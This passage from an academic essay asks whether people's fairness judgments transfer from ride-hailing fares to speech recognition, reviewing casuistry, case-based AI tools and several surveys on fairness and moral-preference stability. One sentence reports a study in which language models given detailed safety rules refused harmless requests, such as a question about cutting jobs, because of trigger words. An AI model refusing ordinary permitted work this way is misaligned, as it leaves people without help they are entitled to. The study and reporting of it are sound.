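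In the next case, drivers serve the district as willingly as any other, but the company's telephone booking line uses software that mishears the local accent. Cars go to the wrong street and callers again wait twelve minutes. The burden is the same, but it has a different cause and now falls on people with the accent, including those who have moved away from the district, and not on newcomers who speak differently. The original reason applies to everyone the software mishears, because they too get a worse deal on a ride through no fault of their own. Some people will also object for a second reason, which is that the software recognizes other callers' speech but not theirs, whether or not the car is late.

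The final case replaces the booking line with a general dictation program that mishears the same accent. No ride is involved, so the original reason no longer applies. Shortening that reason to "a worse deal" would make it fit, but it would then also condemn the ferry that takes longer to reach an island. The objection to being misheard still applies, but it first came in with the booking line. People who condemn the dictation program may well be right, but the verdict on fares doesn't support their view. A researcher who recorded only verdicts would see "unfair" four times in a row and conclude that the judgment had transferred.

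An extra case can separate the two reasons. The booking line still mishears callers, but a clerk listens to each recording and corrects the address before a car sets out, so nobody waits longer. If people still object, they object to being misheard, and that objection may extend to dictation. If they stop objecting, they objected only to the late car, and the company has no judgment to transfer to dictation. Moving from waits to the booking line also changed the cause and the victims at the same time. A case with a human operator who can't follow the accent would help to show whether it matters that software is at fault.

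The company can't tell from any case in the chain how many errors are too many, and once the cases no longer involve a ride, it can't measure the errors in minutes of delay either.

### Software that learns from cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program that turns verdicts on cases into a rule. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates it with a car that can take control from its driver. An ethicist describes a situation, says which of two actions is better, and scores how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties. In one case the driver swerves round an object into a clear lane, and the car should leave the driver in control. In another the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over.

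GenEth stores each case as the better action's scores minus the worse action's. With the duties in the order of preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, the swerving case is (0, 0, 2) and the drifting case is (0, 2, −2). The program begins with a rule so permissive that it accepts the ethicist's verdicts and their opposites alike. It then raises the minimum for each duty until the rule rejects the opposites. If one set of minimums can't cover every verdict, it adds an alternative set. After these two cases the rule is that an action is preferable if

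- it does better on staying in lane by at least 1, or
- it does worse by no more than 1 on staying in lane and no more than 1 on autonomy.

This is not a weighted sum, so it doesn't rely on what Kagan called the additive fallacy.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a new duty or use a finer scale. This would be useful at the end of the chain. If an ethicist had recorded the booking line and the dictation program only as "serves one group worse", and condemned one but not the other, GenEth would require her to enter the difference. But it can detect the contradiction only after somebody has judged the dictation program, which a company relying on ride-hailing data has not done.

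To test GenEth, the Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions came from four domains: assisted driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and deciding whether to press a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on each question. The 88 per cent figure somewhat overstates the program's performance, because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. The program learned a separate principle for each domain, and the test didn't apply any principle outside its own domain.

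In an earlier attempt, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on examples of killing and letting die, with different motives and consequences, and had it classify new cases directly from those examples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Guarini concluded that casuistry alone was not enough for a moral machine.

A newer approach is to keep the cases and use them to guide a language model. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a library of judged cases that could guide a chatbot's answers in this way. They began with 33 legal questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which details would change their view of a suitable reply, such as whether children play the game.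 GPT-4 then rewrote the question, changing one such detail at a time. In three versions, for example, the company's advertisers collect no data, collect it only for themselves, or collect it and share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate five kinds of reply to each version, from a refusal to a detailed answer, for appropriateness and possible harm.

This resembles casuistry, except that software writes the intermediate cases. The paper explains how to build a library of cases but doesn't test whether a chatbot behaves better with one. Feng and colleagues designed the process to work in any domain, but they consulted new experts when they moved from law to medicine and mental health, and they would need new cases too.

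*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023; final version 2025) tested the use of precedents with three Reddit communities that decide which comments to remove and two groups of people who rate how toxic posts are. For each new post, software found the 15 past cases closest to it in meaning. A person or a language model marked which of them were real precedents, and the decision followed from those. In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's own judgments more often than written rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents and by 21 to 33 when language models did.

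The gain depended on making the precedents binding. When people in those four groups read the same past cases but could decide as they liked, they did not do significantly better than people with written rules. In the fifth group, a forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, people with precedents did better than people with rules only when they could decide as they liked. The precedents always came from the same group and task as the new post, so these results support using cases within a domain but don't show whether this works between domains.

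*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports using cases rather than long rulebooks. The researchers trained language models on reasoning from either detailed safety rules or a few simple rules with illustrative cases. The models trained with cases were better at refusing harmful requests and more helpful with harmless ones. When the researchers put the detailed rules in the prompt instead, models refused more harmless requests, apparently because they reacted to words such as "eliminate" even in a question about cutting jobs at a company.

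However, a ride and a transcript differ in many ways, and language models may have difficulty with such comparisons. In experiments on invented credit card applications, *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) found that the models could reason from past cases when few factors were involved but struggled as the number grew.

Other tools leave the verdicts to people. Students in two university classes used *PolicyCraft* (2024) to write rules on AI in their coursework by voting on and discussing hypothetical cases. *Botender* (2025) generates such cases automatically to show a community where its members disagree about how their chatbot should behave. A speech company could use a similar tool to write the cases in a chain and find the one where people start to disagree.

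### Starting points, long chains and likeness

The choice of starting case can determine the verdict. Hardly anyone thinks a publisher wrongs speakers of a dialect by selling a dictionary of standard English. If the dictionary becomes an app, and users can first speak the word they want to look up and later whole sentences, the result is a dictation program that is less useful to some people without being unfair to anyone. The chain of cases that started with ride-hailing fares led to the same program, but to the verdict that it is unfair.

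Keenan shows the same problem in a real dilemma about whether a religious order may reject a healthy applicant only because he is HIV-positive. Rejection looks reasonable when compared with the medical examination that orders routinely require, but it looks like discrimination when compared with a school testing prospective teachers for HIV to save money. Keenan concedes that the choice of paradigm case steers the discussion, but replies that casuists now make that choice in public, where others can dispute it.

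The philosopher Carson Strong prefers to compare each new case with at least two paradigms. In *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken*, he argues that this version withstands all five of the usual objections, including the one about starting points, while Jonsen's version, with a single paradigm, withstands four. If the company considers both the fares and the dictionary, it has to ask which one the dictation program resembles more, including whether people depend on the program at work and whether the company advertised it as working for everyone. This is an improvement, but a company that picks both paradigms can still pick two that suit it, since it stands to profit from the answer, as did the merchants who went to the scholars in Paris.

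Critics also say that a series of small steps can lead to any conclusion. If one in ten of those who still agree drops out at each step, 73 per cent remain after three steps and only 35 per cent after ten. The order in which people read the cases may also affect their answers.

Casuists reply by measuring each case against the paradigm as well as against its neighbour. Tallmon describes how Jonsen does this for decisions to withhold life support. Jonsen starts with a patient whose brain is dead, whom doctors have no duty to treat. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. People agree about the first case and disagree more as the cases move away from it, and Jonsen takes a case's distance from the paradigm as a guide to how strong the duty to treat is. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of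 clinical ethics* quotes Jonsen as writing that a casuist should "appreciate the shift from moral certainty to moral doubt".

That paper also reports an objection from Richard Zaner, who thought casuists talk when they should listen to the person facing the decision. An engineer might apply a judgment about the booking line to the dictation program without any doubt, even though a speaker whose words both systems get wrong would doubt that it carries over.

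The hardest objection is that judging similarity requires a standard. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and a casuist who already knew which similarities mattered would have something very like a principle. Chen and Zhang's software looks for texts with a similar meaning, which works fairly well for comments on the same forum. If it searched a library of ride-hailing disputes for a match to a complaint about a garbled court transcript, it might return a case in which a driver misheard an address, and someone would still have to decide whether that case was a precedent.

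Casuists reply that people often recognise a likeness before they can state the rule behind it, and that they discover which circumstances matter by changing one at a time. Casuists also base a verdict on more than one likeness. Jonsen and Toulmin compare a good moral argument to a rope rather than a chain, because its strength comes from many strands.

Judges also rely partly on comparing cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares training AI models to the work of courts. The paper draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that people can agree on a case without agreeing on the theory behind it. But Caputo notes that several rules may fit the past decisions equally well. Judges then choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and these values matter more when the new case is less like the old ones.

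The same thing can happen in the chain from fares to dictation. Two people may agree that the booking line is as unfair as the long waits, one because the car comes late and the other because the machine can't understand the caller. No one could detect this difference from their answers about rides, but they would disagree once asked about the dictation program.

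## Whether people reason alike across domains

People who condemn the booking line may object to the late car or to being misheard. To find out which, researchers have to ask for reasons as well as verdicts, in more than one domain. Few have done this. Of the 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, eleven concerned criminal justice and 23 took place in the United States.

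Three large surveys, each covering several domains, seem at first to conflict. In two, people applied much the same standards to very different decisions, while in the third, most people favored fairness in one scenario but opposed it in another.

### One formula for six decisions

In the survey by Albach and her supervisor, James Wright, each respondent considered one of six decisions, from bail to unemployment aid. The respondent saw eight to ten pieces of information that a program might use in that decision, such as a person's age or credit history. They said how fair it would be to use each piece and rated it on the eight properties that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had proposed for bail.

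People disagreed a great deal about fairness. Albach scored agreement from 0, when answers were spread evenly over "fair", "neutral" and "unfair", to 1, when everyone gave the same answer. Only 10 of the 56 pieces of information scored above 0.5, five of them in the loan domain. Agreement about fairness tended to be higher when people also agreed about the properties, with a correlation of 0.72.

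The next table shows how accurately a person's property ratings predict whether that person will call the information fair or unfair. The data come from Albach's first survey, of 485 people, and exclude "neutral" answers.

| Domain | Trained and tested here | Trained elsewhere, tested here | Trained here, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 82.6% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Child protection | 82.7% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
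| Hospital care | 78.8% | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Insurance rates | 80.5% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Loans | 87.6% | 86.4% | 80.2% |
| Unemployment aid | 77.7% | 77.4% | 82.4% |

The first two columns show how much accuracy falls when a predictor is trained in another domain. The loss ranges from 0.3 percentage points for unemployment aid to 2.2 for child protection, and averages about 1. This slightly understates the loss, because the predictors from another domain were trained on all the answers there, while those from the same domain were trained on only half. The loss is still small, and much less than the drop in accuracy when Albach repeated the bail survey of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues with new respondents. Her accuracy was 82.6 per cent, compared with their 90.5, probably because her data were noisier.

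Accuracy depended mainly on which domain the predictor was tested on. Judgments about loans were easy to predict from any of the other domains, while judgments about unemployment aid were hard to predict. Unemployment aid looks like the best source in the last column partly because its predictor was never tested on unemployment aid.

A small loss is less impressive if always guessing the more common answer does nearly as well. Albach plots that baseline beside her results. Many of the predictors that used just one property barely beat it or didn't beat it at all, though the one that used relevance was an exception.

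### Relevant, accurate or simply fair

In most domains, a person's view of whether the information was relevant to the decision predicted their verdict better than the other seven properties combined. Relevance was also the only property with a statistically significant weight in all six domains. This makes the success of the transfer less surprising. If one property dominates, two predictors can weight it quite differently and still give the same answers, because "call it fair if the person finds it relevant" is the same rule whether relevance has a weight of 1 or 3. Counting correct yes-or-no answers doesn't reveal those weights, which a speech company needs when choosing between recognisers.

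Albach also suspected that some respondents took "relevant" to mean "fair to use" rather than "likely to make the decision more accurate". If so, the predictor had partly been given the judgment it was meant to predict, and it would work in any domain, even one where people reasoned completely differently.

To find out, she ran the survey again with 585 new people and replaced relevance with a plainer statement, that using the information would increase the accuracy of the decision. Predictions got somewhat worse in every domain except the hospital one, so some people probably had been using "relevant" as another word for "fair". In most domains, "increases accuracy" alone still gave better predictions than the other seven properties combined. In a third version, 592 people rated only those seven. The weights of reliability and of causing the outcome went up, but the predictions hardly improved,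 so including relevance had not masked another strong predictor.

People cite many reasons besides accuracy when they explain their moral judgments. In a pilot survey, Albach let 425 people choose their reasons from a list of all eight properties, and each property was chosen by at least 30 per cent of them. Fewer than 9 per cent wrote in a reason of their own. A sincere reason can still add nothing to a prediction of someone's judgment, for instance if people cite privacy mostly when they also think the information is useless.

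Accuracy dominated with two exceptions, each in a particular group of respondents. Among respondents who weren't white, neither relevance nor accuracy had a significant weight in the hospital domain, and the best single predictor in the second survey was whether the information could cause the outcome, in this case a return to hospital. Among respondents who weren't men, accuracy lost its lead in the insurance domain and no other property replaced it. Smaller samples may partly explain these exceptions. About 68 per cent of respondents were white and 59 per cent were male, so excluding either group makes real effects harder to detect. But sample size doesn't explain why a different property came out ahead in the hospital domain, a difference that a company would have missed if it had fitted one formula to the whole sample.

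Accuracy is also awkward to transfer from ride-hailing to speech recognition. A speech recogniser's output can be checked against the words the person spoke, and a bail program's prediction later turns out true or false, but a fare has no right answer in this sense. Respondents asked whether using a passenger's neighbourhood makes the fare more accurate have to guess what it should match, such as the cost of the trip or the most the passenger would pay. Accuracy best predicts verdicts in Albach's six domains, but it may have no clear meaning in ride-hailing, where our company has its data.

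Her questions were also about which information a program may use, such as a person's age. She didn't ask how large a difference in results between old and young is tolerable. The nearest question about speech is whether a recogniser may use a guess about the speaker's dialect. Most people might say yes, since the guess makes the transcript more accurate, but we couldn't infer from that how large a remaining gap in errors between Black and white speakers they would tolerate.

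### Five qualities and a hundred uses

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of cases in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They wrote descriptions of 100 things that people or organisations might do with AI or to it, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons. Forty were personal uses, forty were organisational uses, and twenty were ways of treating AI itself, such as thanking an assistant or deleting a companion that asks not to be "killed". The 589 respondents matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation, and each judged 12 descriptions.

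For each description, people ticked which of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7. In a pilot with 120 people, these five qualities had been the most predictive of twelve candidates. Eriksson and colleagues averaged the answers to each description and fitted a linear equation, in which the predicted rating is a constant plus, for each quality, a weight times the share of people who ticked it.

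They tested the equation by fitting it to 99 of the 100 uses, predicting the average rating of the one left out, and repeating this for every use. The predictions explained 91.4 per cent of the variance in the average ratings. Predictions from risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 per cent, so the other three qualities matter too.

However, this test leaves out one use and never a whole domain. When the equation predicts what people think of AI that sets criminal sentences, it has already learned from AI that judges small claims and AI that interrogates suspects. Better evidence about transfer comes from fitting the equation to each domain separately, which gave these weights:

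| | Personal uses | Organisational uses | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.90 | 5.92 | 6.44 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 | −2.01 |
| Benefits someone | 2.72 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 | −2.73 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 | −2.74 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 | −0.99 | −0.81 |

Every quality counts in the same direction in all three domains, so risk never makes a use more acceptable and benefit never makes it less so. This supports philosophers who think some features always count in the same direction, at least for qualities this general. But the weights differ between domains. Benefit has the largest weight for personal uses, while its weight for organisations can't be distinguished from zero. Reduced accountability has a clear weight for organisations and practically none for personal uses.

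Eriksson and colleagues conclude that people use the same moral toolkit for every kind of AI. Their published figures allow a harder test of that claim, applying the equation from one domain to another. The equation for organisational uses explains about 85 per cent of the variance in ratings of the 20 treatments of AI, almost as much as the 87 per cent explained by the equation fitted to those treatments. The equation for personal uses explains only about half. For example, people rated apologising to an AI system 5.25, well on the acceptable side. The personal equation predicts 3.7, on the unacceptable side, because it starts from a low constant and needs perceived benefit to raise it, and only 27 per cent of people saw any benefit in apologising to a machine.

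One domain was therefore a good source for the target and the other a poor one, although respondents had ticked the same five boxes in both. It would have been hard to predict which would be better. Half of the twenty treatments are things a private person does, so one would have expected the personal equation to suit those well enough.

The hundred uses include neither fares nor transcripts, though one item is about insulting a voice assistant. More importantly for our purposes, none of the five qualities concerns unequal results for different groups. In the earlier example, recogniser X′ has a lower average error rate and Y′ has a smaller gap between groups. If people find the two equally risky, beneficial, honest, natural and accountable, the equation predicts the same rating for both. It might predict very well whether the public will accept automatic court transcripts, but it would not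 help determine how equal the results should be across groups.

### Ratings that may already contain the verdict

The problem with "relevant" could affect these ratings too. A person who hates the idea of a robot nanny may tick "risky", "dishonest" and "unnatural" just to express that dislike. The equation would then be using one measure of dislike to predict another.

In the first of two checks, Eriksson and colleagues compared how people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable ranked the uses on each quality. The two groups largely agreed on risk, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.66 for accountability, 0.59 for dishonesty and 0.55 for unnaturalness. It was only 0.20 for benefit, so supporters and opponents had quite different ideas about which uses benefit anyone.

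The second check removes the influence of how many supporters a use has. If 80 per cent of a use's opponents and 40 per cent of its supporters call it risky, its neutral score is the average of the two, 60 per cent, however many people are in each group. With these scores, the five qualities explained 46.6 per cent of the variance instead of 91.4 per cent.

Eriksson and colleagues call the check highly conservative and take the result as support. The result probably is too low. Each use had about 70 raters, so for something like AI control of nuclear weapons the supporters must have been a handful of people, and averaging their ticks gives a very noisy score. Even so, the figure fell by half, so the 91.4 per cent can't be read as the accuracy one would get from an independent description of a use. An engineer who scored a new product on the five qualities without asking the public should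 expect lower accuracy, though nobody knows how much lower.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had looked for a related problem in their bail survey. They compared property ratings from people who also answered questions about fairness with ratings from people who didn't, and found hardly any difference. This suggests that the fairness questions had little effect on the ratings, but people may still have an opinion before anyone asks, and that opinion may influence how they rate the properties.

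### Priorities that change with the scenario

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans to choose between goods instead of rating properties. Each person imagined being subject to a program in one of four scenarios: an insurer setting a premium based on the risk of heart disease, a firm hiring a software engineer, a bank setting a mortgage rate, or a court setting a prison sentence.

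Even whether people found the program acceptable depended on the scenario. About 33 per cent found it acceptable for the program to assess prisoners, compared with 44 to 48 per cent in the other three scenarios. People preferred a human assessor in every scenario except insurance, where the two came out about equal.

In one version of the survey, the program favoured people with brown hair. The developer could reduce this bias only at a cost, and respondents chose among four options ranging from "strong bias, no cost" to "no bias, high cost". The table shows the share who chose one of the two fairer options.

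| Cost of removing the bias | Prison | Hiring | Mortgage | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate decisions | 20% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| A private fact about the person may leak | 63% | 76% | 40% | 46% |
| The number of women in the training data may leak | 73% | 67% | 43% | 44% |
| Employees can manipulate the program more easily | 40% | 51% | 33% | 45% |

(The insurance figure for private facts is doubtful. The paper reports that 54 per cent chose privacy, but its breakdown of the same answers adds up to 61.)

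In every scenario, more respondents chose accuracy than fairness, which agrees with Albach's finding about what people care about. In the other version of the survey, 60 to 74 per cent chose accuracy over protection from manipulation. The differences between scenarios in the first row aren't statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that people weigh accuracy and fairness alike in all four. Each scenario had about 100 respondents for this question, so the 12-point difference between hiring and prison has a margin of error of about 12 points. The true difference could be anywhere from zero to over 20 points. In their survey about skin cancer and flu, Srivastava and colleagues did find that people gave accuracy more weight when more was at stake.

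Respondents also judged a mild form of bias. Several wrote that favouring one group is better than putting another down, or that a few lucky brunettes did little harm as long as everyone else got a correct result. Bosri and colleagues chose hair colour to keep existing prejudices out of the answers, so a willingness to tolerate a bonus for brunettes is little evidence of whether people would tolerate worse transcripts for Black speakers.

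Priorities changed in the second and third rows. When people had to choose between removing the bias and keeping a private fact secret, 76 per cent chose to remove the bias in the hiring scenario and 40 per cent in the mortgage scenario, a drop of 36 points. For the number of women, the drop from the prison scenario to the mortgage scenario was 30 points.

However, the private fact also differed between scenarios. The insurer might learn that an applicant suffers from depression, the employer that an applicant has a criminal record, the bank that a client belongs to a minority, and the court that a prisoner is rich. Perhaps people would protect information about depression and minority status more than information about wealth and criminal records in any setting. Some comments suggest this, as several respondents thought an employer ought to know about a criminal record anyway. To isolate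 the effect of the setting, an experiment would have to use the same fact, such as depression, in all four scenarios.

The third row comes close to doing this, since the number of women was the fact at risk in every scenario. Respondents still favored fairness in prison and hiring, and privacy for mortgages and insurance, so the choice of private fact is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still have had some influence, because the question about the private fact comes just before the one about women. People who had just decided to keep their depression from an insurer may have remained inclined to protect privacy.

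A speech company faces this kind of choice if it guesses speakers' dialects to reduce the error gap, because the guess reveals something about them. If the pattern Bosri and colleagues found held for speech, people might accept the guess in recorded job interviews but object to it on a bank's telephone line. This is speculation, but it shows why acceptance in one setting is a poor guide to acceptance in another.

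### Stable standards, unstable facts

The surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they controlled for different things. Albach's respondents rated the properties again in each domain, so only the step from properties to verdict carried over. Eriksson and colleagues also had respondents tick properties again for each use, but that step carried over only in part. Bosri and colleagues asked for verdicts without property ratings, so their results also reflect any differences in how people saw the four scenarios.

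A person can apply the same standard in two domains and still make different choices. Suppose someone accepts a leak of personal information only if the information is relevant to the decision and leaking it does little harm. She will let an employer see a criminal record but stop an insurer from seeing a diagnosis of depression. A researcher who recorded only her choices would see her put fairness first in one scenario and privacy first in the other, even though her standard hadn't changed.

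If everyone were like her, a company could transfer people's standards as long as it asked them about the properties of the new case. This would still save respondents time, because they could say whether a misheard word is harmful, or whether speakers had any choice, faster than they could make a long series of comparisons between recognisers.

But the weights in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues differed between domains, even with fresh ratings. One can always reply that a finer list of properties would remove the differences. Perhaps "benefits someone" means a benefit to oneself in personal uses and to the company in organisational ones, and people care less about the second. This may well be right, but it also means the company can't tell whether its list is fine enough until it has collected some verdicts about speech recognition.

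### The same average from different people

None of the three main surveys tested transfer by having the same person judge two domains. They compared one group's answers about bail with another group's answers about loans. This comparison can show that two populations have similar views on average, but not that a person's view of one domain predicts their view of the other.

In the earlier example, people prefer the more equal system, for both rides and speech, if they give the gap between groups a weight above one third. If half of all people gave it a weight of 0.2 in each domain and the other half gave it 0.8, half would prefer the more equal system in each domain. A survey that asked different people about rides and speech would then suggest that judgments transfer perfectly. But the people who mind a gap in waiting times could be the ones who don't mind a gap in transcript accuracy,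 and vice versa. In that case, using people's choices about rides to predict their choices about speech would give the wrong answer for everyone.

How far individuals can differ while the totals stay put follows from the totals. If a share p of people picks the fair option in one domain and a share q picks it in another, the share who pick the same side in both lies between

|p + q − 1| and 1 − |p − q|

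If each domain splits evenly, the share of people who would stay on the same side in both could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. For the accuracy question of Bosri and colleagues, with 32 per cent in hiring and 20 per cent in prison, it is between 48 and 88 per cent. For the private fact, with 76 per cent in hiring and 40 per cent in the mortgage scenario, it is between 16 and 64 per cent, so at least 36 per cent of people would have to change sides, apart from sampling error. Surveys that put each scenario to a separate group can therefore prove that a transfer fails for many people. They can prove that most people would stay on the same side only when both majorities are large and agree. This is the case for accuracy in the prison and insurance scenarios, where at least 58 per cent would have to put accuracy first in both.

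People also differ in ways that average ratings don't show. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, differences between the uses made up 36.7 per cent of the variance in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people and from noise. An equation based only on each use's average rating can therefore explain little more than a third of the variation in individual ratings, even if it predicts every average exactly. According to the paper's abstract, the five qualities also predicted individuals' judgments of uses left out of the fit. But each respondent saw either personal or organisational descriptions, so those predictions too would be within one of the two categories.

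A company could fairly answer that it doesn't care about individuals. It will sell one recogniser to everybody, so it needs to know only how many people prefer X′ and how many prefer Y′, not which people, and a match between populations is enough. This answer fails if the recogniser adapts to each user's preferences, or if the two products affect different groups of people. People with more experience of AI tend to find its uses more acceptable, though the correlation in the same survey is a modest 0.22. If frequent users of ride-hailing apps are more comfortable with technology than the witnesses and job applicants whose speech a machine transcribes, the riders' average will overstate the second group's tolerance, and only a model that works for individuals could correct for the difference.

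### Asking the same people about both

No published study seems to have asked the same people about both ride-hailing and speech recognition. Albach had 50 people judge four domains each, but this was a pilot to test whether mentioning machine learning changed their answers. Mentioning it had no noticeable effect.

*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) has the closest design. Its 197 respondents each judged five uses of AI. One group judged jobs that AI might take over, including lawyer, primary school teacher and telemarketer, and the other judged health tools, from medical advice to recipe suggestions. People accepted the health tools more readily and disagreed more about the jobs. But nobody judged both a job and a health tool, so this study too compares the categories using different people.

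Two features of that survey would be worth copying. Respondents completed a sentence about what would change their minds, such as "should not be developed if", which could reveal conditions that a researcher hadn't thought to vary. Mun and colleagues also classified the explanations as weighing costs and benefits or as following a rule, and found rules more often where people rejected a use. Someone who thinks that teaching children requires a human being isn't trading that off against anything, so no weight will represent the view well. If people weigh costs and benefits when they judge fares but follow rules when they judge court transcripts, a formula based on the first set of judgments won't fit the second.

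A study comparing ride-hailing and speech recognition would first have to measure how much weight each person gives to the gap between groups in each domain. One way is to keep the unequal option fixed and make the equal option worse with each question. In the ride questions, the unequal option has one district waiting 8 minutes and another 4, while the equal option has everyone waiting 6.5 minutes in the first question, then 7, 7.5 and 8. In the speech questions, the unequal option has a recogniser getting 14 words in a hundred wrong for one group and 6 for the other, while the equal option has it getting 11 wrong for everyone, then 12, 13 and 14. If the groups in each domain are equal in size, the badness formula from the earlier examples implies that a person who accepts an equal wait of 7 minutes but refuses 7.5 has a weight between 0.25 and 0.375. If that weight carries over to speech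 recognition, the same person will accept 12 errors for everyone and refuse 13.

The last question in each series checks for levelling down. If everyone waits 8 minutes, the worse-off district gains nothing and the other waits 4 minutes longer. Anyone who still chooses equality has a weight of at least 0.5, and the researcher should ask whether that person means it.

The study would also need a threshold, so participants should judge each system on its own and say whether a company may use it at all. They should then rate the properties that might explain a change in judgment: how much harm the burden does, whether those affected agreed to it, whether they can go elsewhere, and whether helping one group takes something from another. If a person tolerates a larger gap for rides because passengers see the fare beforehand, she should tolerate a smaller one in a variant where they don't. If she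 tolerates the same gap in that variant as in speech recognition, she was applying the same standard to both domains.

The researcher would predict each person's answers about speech from that person's own answers about rides, then compare this with a prediction from other people's answers about speech. If the second prediction is more accurate, a small survey on speech would be more useful than any amount of data on rides, even from the same people. A third prediction, from the person's own earlier answers about speech, would show how accurate a prediction could be, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

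Respondents who have just condemned unequal waits for rides may condemn unequal accuracy in speech recognition a minute later to seem consistent, which would make their judgments look more transferable than they are. Half the respondents should therefore start with speech recognition, and some should wait weeks before answering about the second domain.

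## Whether judgments are stable enough to transfer

If a person would answer the same question about rides differently next week, her answer today is a poor guide to what she thinks about speech recognition. A researcher who compares her answers about the two domains may mistake a change over time for a difference between domains. Researchers therefore have to repeat questions before they test transfer.

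Suppose a respondent picks the more equal of two dispatch systems nine times out of ten and, for no discernible reason, the other one the tenth time. A model of her choices can do no better than predict the more equal system every time, which makes it right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) defines it as the performance of the true model, the one that generated the data.

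Researchers rarely know someone's usual answer, because they ask each question once. Suppose the same respondent would also pick the more equal speech recogniser nine times out of ten, so that her view transfers perfectly. One answer about rides will match one about speech if both are her usual answer (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are exceptions (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82 per cent of the time. If everyone were like her, almost one person in five would appear in a survey to judge the two domains differently, even though nobody does.

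A researcher who has measured this inconsistency can correct for it. If only 70 per cent of the answers match, and t is the share of people who hold the same view in both domains, then

0.82t + 0.18(1 − t) = 0.70, so t ≈ 0.81

The judgment transfers for 81 per cent of people, although the raw figure was 70.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used people's consistency as a benchmark in this way. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey. Two weeks later, people gave the same answer as before 79.5 per cent of the time. The model predicted 72.8 per cent of answers correctly when it had both the interview and the person's other survey answers. Always guessing the most common answer would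 have scored 59.3 per cent, so the model covered about two thirds of the distance between guessing and people's own consistency. The 79.5 per cent isn't a strict limit, since a model that knew everyone's usual answers could beat it, just as 90 per cent beats 82 in the example.

Few researchers collect the second round of answers that such a benchmark needs. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language-processing research reported whether the same person gave the same label twice.

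### The same kidney choice in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to repeat the same moral choices more often than most studies do. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, people read about 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose who in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions.

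On three easy pairs of patients, people gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second was obese and had no dependents, but would gain 20 years of life and had waited three years. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs, and some split their answers evenly on a controversial pair.

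The measure overstates how consistent people are. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 showings would score about 59 per cent on average, because one patient would usually come up more often than the other. The published averages and spreads imply that two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair agreed only about 80 per cent of the time.

The best explanation for this inconsistency was that the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights with the usual scoring formula, and people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the pair described above. When a window asked them to confirm their choice, they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The number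 of differences didn't matter much either, since one of the easy pairs differed in as many features as the controversial ones.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn the weights, because close calls are the most informative. In the earlier example, a person prefers dispatch system Y to X if b, her weight for the gap, is above one third. Suppose her b is 0.4, and one point of badness is one point of score. X then scores 7.6 and Y 7.4, so she picks Y only 55 per cent of the time. The recognisers X′ and Y′ score 13.2 and 12.8, so she picks Y′ 60 per cent of the time. Her answers about rides and speech will match 51 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, even though her weight is the same in both domains. If b were 2, the two answers would almost always match, but we would learn only that her weight is well above one third.

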